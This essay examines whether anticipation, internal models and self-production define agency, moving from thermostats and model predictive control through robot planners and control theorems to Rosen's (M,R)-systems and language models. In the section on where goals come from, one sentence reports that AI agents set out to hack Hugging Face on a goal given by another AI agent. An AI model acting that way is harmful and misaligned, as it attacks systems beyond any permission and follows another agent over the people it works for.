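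Delay is a common cause of such swings. Suppose the thermostat in the test room receives each reading an hour late. When the room drops to 17, the thermostat's latest reading is still 18, so it stays off for another hour and the room falls to 16. When the room warms back up to 18, the latest reading is 17, so the thermostat heats for an hour too long and the room reaches 19. The room now swings between 16 and 19 instead of between 17 and 18.

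A controller can remove the extra swing by calculating the present temperature from the old reading. It takes the temperature an hour ago, subtracts 1, and adds 2 if the heater has been on. This restores the original behaviour, but the controller now contains the equation for the room's temperature. Engineers therefore have a practical reason to build models into controllers, unrelated to making the machine more lifelike.

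Model predictive control goes further and uses the model to choose what to do. It works as follows:

1. Take a model that gives the next state from the present state and an action.
2. Fix a horizon, which is the number of steps to look ahead.
3. Choose a cost, a number that is lower for better courses of events, along with any limits the system must respect.
4. Search for the sequence of actions with the lowest forecast cost.
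5. Carry out only the first action of that sequence.
6. Measure the new state and start again from step 4.

The planner in the test room is a small example, with a horizon of three hours. In the ordinary room, a one-hour horizon would be enough, because the planner would still heat at 18 and stay off at 19. A longer horizon helps when something is about to change.

Suppose the room is at 19, and the controller's model includes a delivery that will keep the door open during the second hour. In that hour the room will lose 3 degrees without heating and 1 degree with it. A planner that looks one hour ahead leaves the heater off, because the room will fall only to 18, which is acceptable. The door then opens, and the room falls to 17 even with the heater on. A planner that looks two hours ahead heats at once, reaches 20, keeps heating while the door is open and ends at 19. Acting on an expected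 disturbance before it causes an error is called feedforward.

Repeating the whole calculation every hour adds feedback. If someone leaves a window open, a forecast that doesn't account for it will be wrong, but the next reading will show a colder room, and the new plan will start from that temperature. A controller that carried out all three hours of its plan before taking another reading couldn't correct the error until the end.

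Model predictive control meets Rosen's definition, since forecasts from a model inside the system determine the present action. It compares possible actions at every step instead of waiting for the model to predict trouble, but the definition allows both. Engineers therefore routinely build anticipatory systems in Rosen's sense, so anyone who thinks organisms are special will need a stricter criterion than acting on forecasts.

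### A robot arm that plans with a video model

The model can be learned from data instead of written by hand as an equation. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a robot controller whose model was learned from video. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that the underlying network trained on more than a million hours of internet video. Networks of this type learn to predict a compressed internal description of the hidden parts of a video, rather than their individual pixels.

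At that stage the network was only a predictor, with no information about what a robot's commands do. It scored 39.7 on a test that measures how often a person's next action in a kitchen video is among five guesses. The researchers then trained an additional predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video to forecast the next internal description from the present one and a candidate command. The resulting system, V-JEPA 2-AC, controlled real Franka robot arms without task-specific training or any reward.

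A person gives the arm a task by supplying a picture of the desired result. The controller draws sequences of commands at random and forecasts the result of each. It scores each sequence by the distance between the forecast description and the description of the picture. It then shifts the random draws towards the better sequences and draws again. This procedure is called the cross-entropy method. The arm carries out the first command, the camera takes a new image, and the controller plans again.

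| Part | Planner in the test room | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Model | T(next) = T − 1 + 2u | Network trained on video and robot data |
| Horizon | Three hours | A fixed number of steps |
| Cost | Hours of heating, with a limit of 18 degrees | Distance from the goal picture |
| Search | All eight schedules | Repeated random sampling |
| Carried out | First hour | First command |

The comparison helps show what turns a predictor into an agent. The million hours of video gave the network a great deal of information about how scenes develop, but no goal to apply it to. The arm began to pursue results once the researchers had added information about the effects of commands, a cost function, a search and a motor. Swapping the picture gives the arm a different goal without changing any of the network's weights.

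Later work has kept this design. *RoboJEPA* (2026) leaves the image encoder unchanged and enlarges the action-conditioned predictor, training it on data from several kinds of robot. It still describes sampling-based search as the main method for this kind of planning. *Physically Viable World Models* (2026) notes that V-JEPA 2-AC plans from vision alone, without explicitly constraining its forecasts to obey the laws of physics. The paper also compares V-JEPA 2-AC's plans with physical simulations. A physically impossible forecast would make the arm a worse anticipatory system, but it would still be one, because Rosen did not require the model to be accurate.

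### Must a good controller be a model?

So far, models have been something an engineer may add. The title of a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby makes the much stronger claim that anything that regulates a system well has to be a model of it. If this were true in the ordinary sense of "model", Rosen's requirement would be redundant, because any controller that worked would satisfy it.

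Their theorem is about a regulator that responds to the state of a system, where the state and the response together produce an outcome. A good regulator makes outcomes as predictable as possible, which means minimizing their entropy, a measure of how evenly they spread over different possibilities. If the best regulator might give either of two responses to the same state, both must lead to the same outcome, since otherwise it could lower the entropy by dropping one of them. It can therefore use a single response for each state without making outcomes less predictable. Conant and Ashby call the rule that assigns these responses to states a model.

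A rule that assigns a response to each state is a model only in a thin sense. The thermostat rule "on below 18, otherwise off" is one example, and nobody could use it to forecast anything. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out that such a rule could even assign the same response to every state. They argue that a deterministic policy is no meaningful evidence that an agent has a model of its environment.

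The theorem also leaves out some good regulators. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that it applies only to regulators that are not, in Conant and Ashby's phrase, unnecessarily complex. Suppose two buttons both switch on the same heater. A regulator that picks between them at random controls the room's temperature as well as one that always uses the left button, but the state alone doesn't determine its responses, so it isn't a model even in the thin sense.

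In 1976, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published a more substantial result, the internal model principle. Under suitable conditions, a controller that fully compensates for a class of outside disturbances, such as draughts or a daily temperature cycle, must contain a model of whatever produces them.

The simplest case is a constant disturbance. Replace the on-off heater with an adjustable one, and let the room lose an unknown amount d every hour:

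T(next) = T + p − d

Here p is the heating power, and the target is 20 degrees. Suppose the controller sets p to half the error, (20 − T)/2. The temperature settles only when p equals the heat loss d, so if the room loses 1 degree an hour, it settles at 18 degrees, because the controller needs an error of 2 degrees to produce enough heat to offset the loss.

Suppose the controller also has a memory, m. It heats with power m plus half the error, and each hour it adds a quarter of the error to m. The memory stops changing only when the error is zero, and the temperature then stays constant only if m equals d. The room therefore settles at 20 degrees, with the size of the draught stored in the memory. Once the error is zero, m stays constant, which works because the draught is constant too. If the draught rose and fell every day, the controller would need something inside it that rose and fell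 in step.

This is much closer to a real model than a rule from states to responses is, but it models the disturbance and needn't include the effects of the controller's own actions. The principle also depends on assumptions that don't always hold. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) restate it for a setting where the controller observes the complete state of what it controls, and they find one of the standard assumptions hard to motivate.

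A model in this sense is a simplified copy that changes in step with the original, essentially the relation Rosen required between a natural system and its model. Baltieri and colleagues show that, once the controller has settled, such an internal model is also a special case of Bayesian filtering, the revision of beliefs about a hidden state as evidence comes in. The case is rather trivial, because the beliefs change over time but the controller's observations do not affect them.

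### Beliefs that an observer supplies

Virgo and colleagues keep the claim that every good regulator has a model, but they change what it means to have one. Under their definition, a controller has a model if an observer can consistently interpret it as having beliefs about its environment, which is always possible for a successful controller.

Their construction starts with a "good set", the joint states of controller and environment that the observer counts as success. A controller is a good regulator if the good set contains a collection of states that the controller and environment never leave once they are in it. The observer reads the controller's beliefs off this collection. When the controller is in a given internal state, it "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that the collection pairs with that internal state.

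The copied controller is simple enough to work through. Say it has two internal states, "on" after a reading of 18 or less, and "off" after a reading of 19 or more. The good set is every temperature of 18 and above. Take these three pairs:

- off, with the room at 20
- off, with the room at 19
- on, with the room at 18

From the first pair, the room cools to 19 and the controller stays off, which gives the second pair. The room then cools to 18 and the controller switches on, which gives the third. Heating returns the room to 19 and the system to the second pair. The system never leaves the list, so the copy is a good regulator. An observer can say that the controller believes the room is at 19 or 20 when it is "off" and at 18 when it is "on". These beliefs also update correctly. If the controller believes "19 or 20", does nothing for an hour and then reads 18, the only possibility left is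 18, which is the belief that goes with "on".

By this standard the copy has a model, although it computes no forecast. But the observer has made several choices. If the observer leaves the first pair off the list, the other two still form a closed loop, and the copy's "off" state now counts as a belief that the room is at exactly 19. The choice of good set matters even more. The thermostat set to 18 always eventually lets the room fall to 17, so it isn't a good regulator for a limit of 18, but with a limit of 17 it is one and has beliefs too.

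Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that the norms and beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the system, and that different observers may attribute different ones. They also accept that some of the models are trivial. A doorstop does its job by existing, so an observer can credit it with a belief under the theorem, but that belief never changes because the doorstop has only one state. A detective who eliminates suspects as clues come in is at the other extreme, with beliefs that depend on the evidence at every step. The thermostats and the copy lie in between, much nearer to the doorstop.

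The theorem therefore cannot serve as a criterion by itself, because it admits every controller that succeeds at something. It does make Taylor's complaint more precise. The observer chooses the boundary, the good set and the closed collection. Once these are fixed, whether the interpretation is consistent is a mathematical fact. Virgo and colleagues mention a possible remedy, which is to define the good set as the states in which the system still exists. This resembles Soto-Astorga and Letelier's norm for organisms, and it would leave most heating controllers without a goal.

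### Recovering a model from a general agent

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is competent at a wide enough range of goals, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct how its environment works. Whether the choices contain this information doesn't depend on interpretation.

The environment in their theorem has a finite number of states, and its rules never change. The agent sees the full state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. It receives a goal and the history so far, and returns an action. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then in the next step switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. The depth of the goal, n, is the length of its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance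 any policy could achieve.

An investigator can recover the agent's model through a series of forced bets. Suppose a faulty heater starts with probability 0.7 each time someone presses its switch, and the investigator wants to learn that number from the agent alone. The investigator gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press a red button first, and then it succeeds if the heater starts in at most r of the next ten tries. Or it can press a blue button first, and then it succeeds if the heater starts in more than r of them. The agent can't influence the heater's reliability, so its best choice is to bet on the likelier result, and its first press shows which result that is.

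With r = 6, "more than six" has a probability of about 65 per cent, so a perfect agent presses blue. With r = 7, "at most seven" has a probability of about 62 per cent, so it presses red. The investigator sees the choice flip at 7 and can conclude that the heater's reliability lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. Goals with a hundred tries would narrow this range to a width of about 0.01. The investigator only needs the agent's first action for each goal, so nobody has to carry out the tries. Repeating this for every state, action and possible result gives a complete world model.

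An imperfect agent may flip a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate less exact. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The table gives the largest possible error for P = 0.5:

| Depth of goals | Failure rate 0.1 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

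Greater goal depth can compensate for a low success rate. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals a thousand steps deep must still carry accurate information about its environment. Rare events are an exception. An error of 0.02 is small compared with a probability of 0.5 but twenty times as large as a probability of 0.001, so the agent may have learned almost nothing about a fault that occurs once in a thousand presses.

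For n = 1 the formula divides by zero and gives no limit on the error. Richens and colleagues prove that this limitation applies to any method. An agent that cares only about the next state needs to know which action is most likely to produce the result, but not how likely. If one switch works 90 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, the agent presses the first. It would do the same if the figures were 20 and 10 per cent, so no procedure can recover the probabilities from its choices. An agent with longer goals has to compare sequences of events, and those comparisons depend on the actual probabilities.

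The theorem requires the agent to be competent at every goal, which is a severe condition, and Richens and colleagues tested what happens without it. They trained agents on random experience in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error shrank with depth at about the rate in the formula. This is good evidence that the method can work for agents that fail at some goals, though the test environment was very small.

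*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the other restrictions by extending the result to agents that choose at random and to environments that the agent sees only in part. An agent therefore can't avoid learning about its environment by choosing at random, though for such agents the proof requires a failure rate below one half. The proof also needs only simpler goals, each offering two alternatives.

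### What a copied controller gives away

The copied controller's only input is a temperature, so an investigator can't give it a goal. The investigator therefore can't offer it bets, and the theorem doesn't apply.

The copy's single rule, "on below 19", gives only partial information about the room. If the room loses k degrees an hour, a planner that has to keep it at or above a limit L heats whenever the temperature is below L + k. The number 19 could therefore come from a limit of 18 and a loss of 1, or from a limit of 17 and a loss of 2. Someone who knows that the limit is 18, and assumes the copy is competent, can work out that the room loses 1 degree an hour. They still can't work out how fast the heater warms the room, because the same rule would be right for a heater that warmed it by 5 degrees an hour.

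Suppose someone trains a better copy that accepts goals, at first only different limits, and later sequences such as "let the room fall to 17, then bring it to 22". With enough of these goals, and with the room restricted to a finite range of temperatures, the theorem applies. Every transition in the test room is certain, so P is either 0 or 1, the numerator is zero, and the formula allows no error. The better copy would then contain the room's exact equation, although its designers never wrote it down and no part of the network need compute it.

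The language model is closer to this better copy than to the original one. A person can write a log in which the caretaker wants 18 degrees, or 21, or a cold room overnight and a warm one by morning, and the commands will change accordingly. If those commands work well for many long-term goals, the system must carry information about how the room responds. We would need experiments to find out whether they do, since we can't tell from the fact that the model predicts text.

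Requiring a general agent to contain a model therefore adds nothing to requiring competence, if "contain" means that someone could recover the model from the agent's choices. If it means, as in Rosen's definition, that the system makes a forecast and acts on it, the requirement adds a claim about mechanism that no amount of competence proves. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem establishes that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

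By the theorem, a table that lists the right first action for every temperature, history and goal contains a world model, and an investigator could extract it. But the table has no forecast to overwrite, so it fails the test that distinguished the forecast trigger from a thermostat set to 21. If the room starts to lose 2 degrees an hour, an engineer can repair the planner by changing one number, but would have to change entries throughout the table. Rosen's requirement is useful for predicting how a system will cope with such a change, or for deciding where to intervene in it. It isn't needed to determine only whether the system can reach many different goals in a stable environment.

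The theorem also holds in only one direction. A competent general agent must encode a model, but a system can have a perfect model without being competent at anything. For example, the screen forecast describes the unheated room without error but does not heat it.

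## Relational biology: systems that make and repair their own model

Relational biologists think that a system with a model and effectors falls short of agency unless it also makes and replaces its own parts. The planner in the test room has a model, acts on its forecasts and takes a new reading every hour. But an engineer wrote its equation, a factory built its heater, and the people in the room chose the limit of 18 degrees. If the heater burns out, the planner keeps sending it commands until somebody calls a technician. A bacterium, by contrast, makes its own sensors and enzymes out of what it takes in, and has to replace them as they wear out.

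Rosen described the difference using Aristotle's four causes. For a loaf of bread, the material cause is the flour and water, the efficient cause is the baker, the formal cause is the recipe, and the final cause is the meal the bread is for. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) treats the causes as roles in an explanation rather than four kinds of force. In a cell, an enzyme is an efficient cause because it carries out a reaction, and the molecules it acts on are a material cause. A thermostat's final cause comes from its user, while a part of an organism has a purpose insofar as it helps maintain the organism.

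### Metabolism, repair and replication

Rosen introduced metabolism-repair systems, or (M,R)-systems, in 1958. The simplest one starts with a single metabolic process, f, which turns materials from a set A into products in a set B:

f: A → B

Siekmann compares f to an enzyme. Real enzymes break down, so Rosen added a repair process, Φ, which makes new copies of f out of the products:

Φ: B → H(A, B)

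Here H(A, B) is a set of possible processes from A to B, and f is one of them. *The Imminence Mapping Anticipates* (Louie, 2016) defines "repair" as any process whose output is also a process, which is closer to replacement than to mending.

Φ breaks down too. Another process could replace it, but that process would need a replacement of its own, and so on without end. Rosen's third process, replication, makes Φ out of f:

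β: H(A, B) → H(B, H(A, B))

This still leaves β without a maker. Rosen's solution was to let one of the products in B do the job of β. The system then needs no further process, because f already makes the products. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) gives the whole arrangement in three equations:

B = f(A),  f = Φ(B),  Φ = β(f),  with β = B

It is hard to see how a product could act as a rule for making repair processes, so a small example may help. Suppose there are two foods (a₁ and a₂), two products (b₁ and b₂), two catalysts (f and g) and two repairers (Φ and Ψ). The catalysts turn foods into products:

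| Catalyst | Given food a₁ | Given food a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| f | makes b₁ | makes b₂ |
| g | makes b₂ | makes b₁ |

The repairers turn products into catalysts:

| Repairer | Given product b₁ | Given product b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Φ | makes f | makes g |
| Ψ | makes g | makes f |

The system starts with food a₁, catalyst f and repairer Φ. The catalyst turns a₁ into b₁, and the repairer turns b₁ into a fresh copy of f. The system must also replace Φ. In the b₁ column of the second table, Φ is the only repairer that makes f. The product b₁ can therefore serve as the rule "given a catalyst, make the repairer that would turn b₁ into that catalyst". Applied to f, this rule gives Φ. This completes a loop in which f makes b₁ from a₁, b₁ makes Φ from f, and Φ makes f from b₁.

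This works because each catalyst appears exactly once in the b₁ column, as Rosen's invertibility condition requires, so one can read the column backwards from catalyst to repairer. A third repairer that turned both products into f would put f in the column twice, and b₁ and f together would no longer determine which repairer to make.

A system is closed to efficient causation if it makes everything that carries out its production processes. The example meets this definition because the system makes its own catalyst, repairer and replication rule. It does not make its food, but the definition does not require it to. Organisms are open to material causation because they need food from outside to survive.

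The equations leave out time, but the same tables can give different results depending on whether repair or replication is quicker. Suppose the food changes to a₂, so that f now makes b₂. If repair happens next, Φ turns b₂ into g instead of f. Replication then makes Φ again, since Φ is the repairer that turns b₂ into g. In the next round, g turns a₂ into b₁, Φ turns b₁ into f, and the system keeps switching between the two catalysts forever. If replication happens before repair, it uses b₂ and f to make Ψ, which turns b₂ into f, and the system settles at once into a new closed arrangement that suits the new food.

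Siekmann argues that the invertibility condition is unnecessary. Any rule that turns f into Φ will do, and a modeller can assign that rule to one of the products. On this view, Rosen assumed closure rather than deriving it from the structure of (M,R)-systems, and the statement that organisms are closed to efficient causation is a hypothesis for biologists to test. The example supports Siekmann, because its loop closes only because of a convenient choice of tables.

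The theory also includes little chemistry. According to *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016), Rosen never worked through an example in abstract chemical notation, and (M,R)-systems have no membrane. It is also unclear how they differ in kind from autocatalytic sets, which are groups of molecules that help produce one another. The best reason to take closure seriously is that cells make their own enzymes, and the equations add little to that evidence.

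### Does closure bring anticipation with it?

Rosen had two theories, one of anticipatory systems, which act on forecasts, and one of (M,R)-systems, which make their own parts. Louie holds that every (M,R)-system is anticipatory. Louie's "Postulate of Life" is that a natural system is an organism if and only if it realises an (M,R)-system. Louie and Poli (2017), in *Complex Systems*, classify living systems as a subclass of anticipatory systems, which are in turn a subclass of "impredicative" systems. On this account, anticipation is necessary for life but not sufficient.

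An impredicative system contains at least one closed path of efficient causation, a loop of processes in which each brings about the next. Closure to efficient causation is stricter because it requires every efficient cause to come from inside the system. Louie and Poli also hold that no algorithm can completely capture an impredicative system, which is a separate dispute.

Louie connects the theories of anticipatory systems and (M,R)-systems by matching their parts. In an anticipatory system, the model acts as a controller that brings about the effector's response, and the effector then resets the model to reflect what the effector has done. In an (M,R)-system, a controller governs metabolism and an effector carries out repair. The path from model to effector and back has the same structure as Rosen's loop of catalyst, product and repairer.

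The planner satisfies the wording of Rosen's 1985 definition, since it contains a model and acts on the model's predictions. But its equation never changes and none of its parts makes another, so it seems to contain no closed path. Under Louie and Poli's nesting, a system without a closed path can't be anticipatory, so either the definition or the nesting would have to be revised.

Whether a system has a closed path depends on what it means for one process to bring about another. Φ builds f, which would otherwise not exist, whereas the planner's model only switches on a heater that somebody else has built. If switching on is enough, a heating controller that updates its own equation has a closed path, and the impredicative systems include some ordinary machines. If only building counts, Rosen's own diagram of a model with effectors contains no closed path. Louie's broad definition of repair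 covers both cases, which makes the connection between the theories easier to draw but weaker.

It is also unclear whether the small (M,R)-system anticipates anything, since no part of it represents a later state or runs ahead of events. One could say that Φ embodies an expectation about the food, because it makes the right catalyst only while the food is a₁, but this is anticipation only in the loose sense that applies to Rosen's forward activation.

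Soto-Astorga and Letelier remark that Rosen never truly joined his theories of (M,R)-systems and anticipation, and that *Life Itself*, his major 1991 book on (M,R)-systems, hardly mentions anticipation. A reader can therefore accept Rosen's account of anticipation without accepting that anticipating systems have to make their own parts. Soto-Astorga and Letelier try to join the two theories by requiring that the model preserve some property of the system.

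### Fabrication, assembly and time

López-Díaz and Gershenson have made the most detailed recent attempt to base a theory of agency on closure. They start from work by the biochemist Jannie Hofmeyr, who replaced the metabolism and repair of Rosen's (M,R)-systems with fabrication (making components) and assembly (putting them together into working machinery). According to *Closing the Loop* (2024), Hofmeyr's (F,A)-systems also include the formal cause, which Rosen's systems leave out. In a cell, a gene is a formal cause because it specifies which protein the machinery will make. If the gene changes, the same machinery makes a different protein. An (F,A)-system makes all its own machinery but can take on new instructions, so it is closed to efficient causation and open to formal causation.

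López-Díaz and Gershenson add a sensing process, which turns outside signals into internal ones, and a response process, which turns internal signals into changes in the cell. The system has to build the machinery for both, just as it builds its enzymes.

They then give each process its own timescale. A part of a cell works only for a while, and other processes have to replace it before it fails. The parts must last long enough to direct faster processes, and replacement must keep up with decay. In the example with two foods, such timescales would determine whether repair or replication came first.

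Once the timescales are set, López-Díaz and Gershenson redescribe the system as a network of probabilities. One term, for example, is the probability of a fabrication process at a later time, given the materials available then and the machinery the system made earlier. They take the organism's internal model to be this whole network of dependencies, which the organism keeps rebuilding, rather than a separate predictor.

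This is far from a model that predicts future states of the world, because each term links the present only to the present or the past. A thermostat with a memory would have terms of the same form. López-Díaz and Gershenson accept that agency does not follow from the construction alone, and that the network is only one possible statistical description of the system.

They use the construction to find out which capacity depends on which relation, by deleting relations and looking at what is left:

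| What remains | What the system can still do |
|---|---|
| The full system | Regenerate itself, revise its instructions, sense its surroundings and respond |
| No sensing or response | Regenerate itself and revise its instructions |
| No separate instructions either | Regenerate itself, with its memory built into its materials |
| Only two processes that maintain each other | Maintain itself in a minimal way |
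| Only a chain in which earlier products affect later reactions | Carry traces of its past, but not maintain itself |
| A single reaction | Turn one substance into another |

Self-maintenance and memory can occur separately, so the two-process loop and the chain differ, but neither is more advanced. The table is therefore not a ranking, and it is not a history of life either. López-Díaz and Gershenson also point out that natural selection can act on a chemical pattern before the pattern maintains itself.

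They distinguish four conditions:

1. Autonomy: the system regenerates the parts and constraints it needs to continue, using matter and energy from outside.
2. Goal-directedness: the system tends towards states in which it can go on existing, and recovers them after a disturbance.
3. Agency: the system adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in the light of possible futures, using an anticipatory structure that it produces and maintains itself.
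4. Open-endedness: the system can change what it senses, what it can do and what counts as success, and not just choose among existing options.

The second condition excludes goals assigned by someone else. The thermostat is therefore not even goal-directed here, although Rosenblueth and colleagues consider its behavior purposeful. The two theories describe the same thermostat behavior but differ on whether a person can give a machine a goal of its own by setting a dial.

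### Measuring closure and anticipation

López-Díaz and Gershenson propose six quantities for telling these conditions apart. Their Semantic Closure Index concerns interpreters, the parts that give a signal its effect, such as a receptor or a switch. Each interpreter i has a weight W for its importance to the system's survival. It counts as internal (1) if the system makes or maintains it and 0 otherwise, and as functional (1) if disturbing it disrupts the link between sensing and action. The index is

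SCI = Σ(W × internal × functional) / ΣW

The forecast trigger has three such parts: a thermometer, a program that computes the forecast and a switch for the heater. All three are functional, but people made them, so the index is 0. For a bacterium it should be close to 1. The weights are also hard to choose for the trigger, because a cold room doesn't threaten the trigger's survival.

They identify anticipation using two numbers. The first is how much predictions of the system's future success improve when the investigator adds the system's internal variables to what can already be observed. The second is how much successful action declines when the investigator disrupts those variables. Both are needed because a variable that only predicts success may be a mere correlate, and one that only affects action may be ordinary feedback.

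The test systems give surprising results if staying at 18 degrees or above is used as a proxy for survival. The trigger can score on the second number, because overwriting its forecast changes what the heater does. It scores zero on the first, because its forecast is always the current temperature minus 3 and so adds no information to the thermometer reading.

The planner does better if its model includes a delivery that will hold the door open, because its stored forecast then includes a coming loss of heat that the thermometer can't show. The improvement disappears if the investigator has also seen the delivery schedule, so the result depends on which variables the investigator counts as observable.

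*E. coli* may score no higher than the trigger on the first number, which tests for anticipation. If its internal signal only reflects the present warmth, an investigator who has measured the warmth learns nothing more by also measuring the signal. The bacterium would then pass the test for closure but fail the one for anticipation. López-Díaz and Gershenson require both for agency, along with a third measure of how closely sensing and action depend on each other. Their standard would exclude the planner, which passes the test for anticipation but not the one for closure, and it might also exclude *E. coli*, the best-known example of a bacterium preparing for the future.

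The other quantities measure how often a system acquires new links between sensing and action, whether it keeps producing novelty, and how efficiently it learns without endangering itself. López-Díaz and Gershenson call the whole set preliminary and leave the experiments to future work. They say it would count against the theory if fixed controllers were indistinguishable from living systems on these tests.

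### From the test room to a system that retrains itself

Of the seven test systems, only the bacterium meets the closure criterion, because only it makes its own machinery. The screen forecast and the forecast trigger both fail, since connecting a forecast to a heater does not make a system produce its own parts. Closure therefore cannot explain what that connection adds.

López-Díaz and Gershenson also conclude that a language model alone is not an agent, because it does not make or maintain its hardware, power supply, training, sensors, effectors or standards of success. They don't rule out artificial agency, since their theory requires a kind of organisation rather than a particular material. If a language model became part of a larger machine that maintained itself, the whole machine would be the agent. Making things isn't enough for agency, however, since a factory can build robots without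 being able to regenerate itself.

A harder case is an AI system that gathers data, retrains its own predictor and uses the new version. Suppose the planner records every temperature and command, and refits its equation to this data each hour. A window breaks when the room is at 19 degrees, and the room then loses 2 degrees an hour instead of 1.

The old equation predicts 18 after an hour without heating, so the heater stays off and the room falls to 17. The heater then comes on, and the old equation predicts 18 again, but the room stays at 17. The system can correct the equation from those two hours. In the new equation, the room loses 2 degrees in an hour without heating, and an hour of heating adds 2. The system has repaired its model without an engineer's help, which Rosen thought a fixed model could not do for itself. But the room is still at 17, because the heater can only balance the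 loss and the system cannot replace the heater.

In Rosen's terms, the predictor and controller correspond to metabolism, since they turn readings into actions and records. The training program corresponds to repair, since it turns records into a new predictor. Whatever makes the training program would correspond to replication. If programmers wrote it, the loop is open at that point. If the AI system also rewrites its own training program, all three processes happen in the software, and a diagram of it would look much like Rosen's.

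| What the system needs | Where it comes from | Closed? |
|---|---|---|
| Records | The system's own operation | Yes |
| Predictor | The training program | Yes |
| Training program | Programmers, or the system if it can rewrite it | Possibly |
| Rule for accepting a new predictor | Programmers | Usually not |
| Limit of 18 degrees | The people in the room | No |
| Chips, thermometer, heater | Factories | No |
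| Replacement of broken parts | Technicians | No |
| Electricity | A power company | No, but organisms also take in energy |

Of the things the system needs from outside, electricity counts least against closure, because organisms also take in energy, plants from sunlight and animals from food. Chips count more against it because they carry out every process in the software, including retraining.

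The line between material and machinery is not always so clear. People cannot make thiamine (vitamin B1), although a form of it helps several of their enzymes catalyze reactions. A defender of closure can call the vitamin a raw material, because the body has to modify it and fit it into an enzyme. But the same argument would make a chip a raw material for a machine that installs its own chips. López-Díaz and Gershenson allow these roles to change with the scale and the question under study, so an investigator has to assign them before looking at the answer.

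They also suggest the more practical test of removing a part and seeing whether the system restores it. If someone deletes the predictor, the system trains another from its records. If someone deletes the training program, recovery depends on whether the system can write a new one. If someone removes the chips, the whole system stops. They classify retraining as the most modest kind of change because it adjusts numbers within a fixed set of variables. A system that found out about deliveries and began to take them into account would change the set itself.

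Researchers disagree about whether this system can be called partly closed. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, a paper on consciousness, use Louie's work to argue that closure is all or nothing. In their view, a system is closed only if every process has its source within it, and adding more mechanical parts never brings it any nearer to closure. López-Díaz and Gershenson prefer to report the evidence for each part separately. Both can be right, since a loop with one gap isn't a loop, but the location of the gap still matters. Reporting the parts separately is more useful to anyone who has to deal with the machine, because it shows what the system depends on people to supply.

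This dependence may be weaker than it appears in the table. A system with money and an internet connection could order a new heater and pay a technician to install it. It would still be open to efficient causation, since people outside the system would make and install the heater, but it would no longer depend on somebody noticing the fault. One could widen the boundary to include the technician, the factory and the power company. That larger system might be closed to efficient causation, but the candidate for agency would then be a whole industry, including its workers.

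### Does it matter where a goal came from?

The main objection to closure is that a system may pursue a goal in the same way no matter who chose it. Two heating machines could use the same equation and planning method. The first builds and replaces its own parts, which stop working below 18 degrees, so it keeps the room at 18 or above. The second is the ordinary planner, and an engineer typed in the 18. As long as both machines are intact, they switch their heaters on and off at the same times.

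The two machines behave differently when something breaks or somebody intervenes. If the thermometer breaks, the first machine makes another, while the second stops working properly. If an engineer types in a target of 10, the second lets the room get cold. The first has no target number to change, and cooling the room would destroy it. Where a goal came from is therefore some guide to how the system will cope with damage and how easily people can redirect it, but a poor guide to what it will do in the short term. In July 2026, AI agents set out to hack Hugging Face even though their goal came from another AI agent and they ran on chips that other people had built.

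Defenders of closure reply that a system without it can't be wrong by any standard of its own. López-Díaz and Gershenson draw on the philosopher Mark Bickhard for this argument. In Bickhard's account, when a system maintains itself by switching between activities, each switch presupposes that present conditions will let the new activity keep the system going. If they don't, the system has made an error and bears the consequences, whether or not anyone observes the error.

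The self-retraining planner is a partial counterexample. When it forecasts 18 degrees and reads 17, it detects the 1-degree difference and corrects its equation. It does this without an observer pointing out the mistake, so a system can detect errors in its forecasts without being closed.

But the planner reduces the difference only because a programmer wrote the rule that way. If the programmer reversed the rule, the planner would choose the equations that fitted its records worst. Its forecasts would become useless, but its chips would run as well as before. A bacterium with its regulation reversed would probably die. The reply therefore has some merit, because closure gives a system a stake in getting things right, which is more than the ability to notice its errors.

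A system that has a stake in being right may still fail to notice its mistakes. A bacterium that switches its metabolism at the wrong time, for example, may die without any internal signal that it has made a mistake. The planner can detect its mistakes but has no stake in avoiding them.

Survival also doesn't account for everything that organisms pursue. Pacific salmon swim upriver, spawn and die. Few animals look more goal-directed, but the journey does nothing to preserve the fish. It may preserve the lineage, but the individual fish is the system that senses the current and steers. If a salmon can pursue a goal that doesn't serve its own survival, then we can't conclude that a machine has no goals just because it doesn't act to preserve itself.

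## The argument that computer programs can only react

Some relational biologists hold that no computer program anticipates anything. If they are right, the planner does not meet Rosen's definition of an anticipatory system, and a language model can only react, even when it is connected to a command line. They offer a recent argument about language models and a theorem that Rosen published in 1991, which researchers have disputed for more than twenty years.

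### The case against language models

Soto-Astorga and Letelier class language models as reactive, along with the other main kinds of neural network. Their case has four premises:

1. A language model's future states follow from its past states by way of parameters, which are either fixed or updated by gradient descent (the small numerical corrections that training makes).
2. It contains a statistical compression of its training data, not a model that runs ahead of the world.
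3. Computation is substrate-neutral, meaning that the same program can run on many kinds of hardware, so nothing in a program can physically match an environment.
4. It has no internal norm, so it can't make a mistake.

### States that follow from earlier states

A reactive system, in their account, is one that obeys an equation of this form:

E(t + k) = H(E(t), p₁, …, pₙ)

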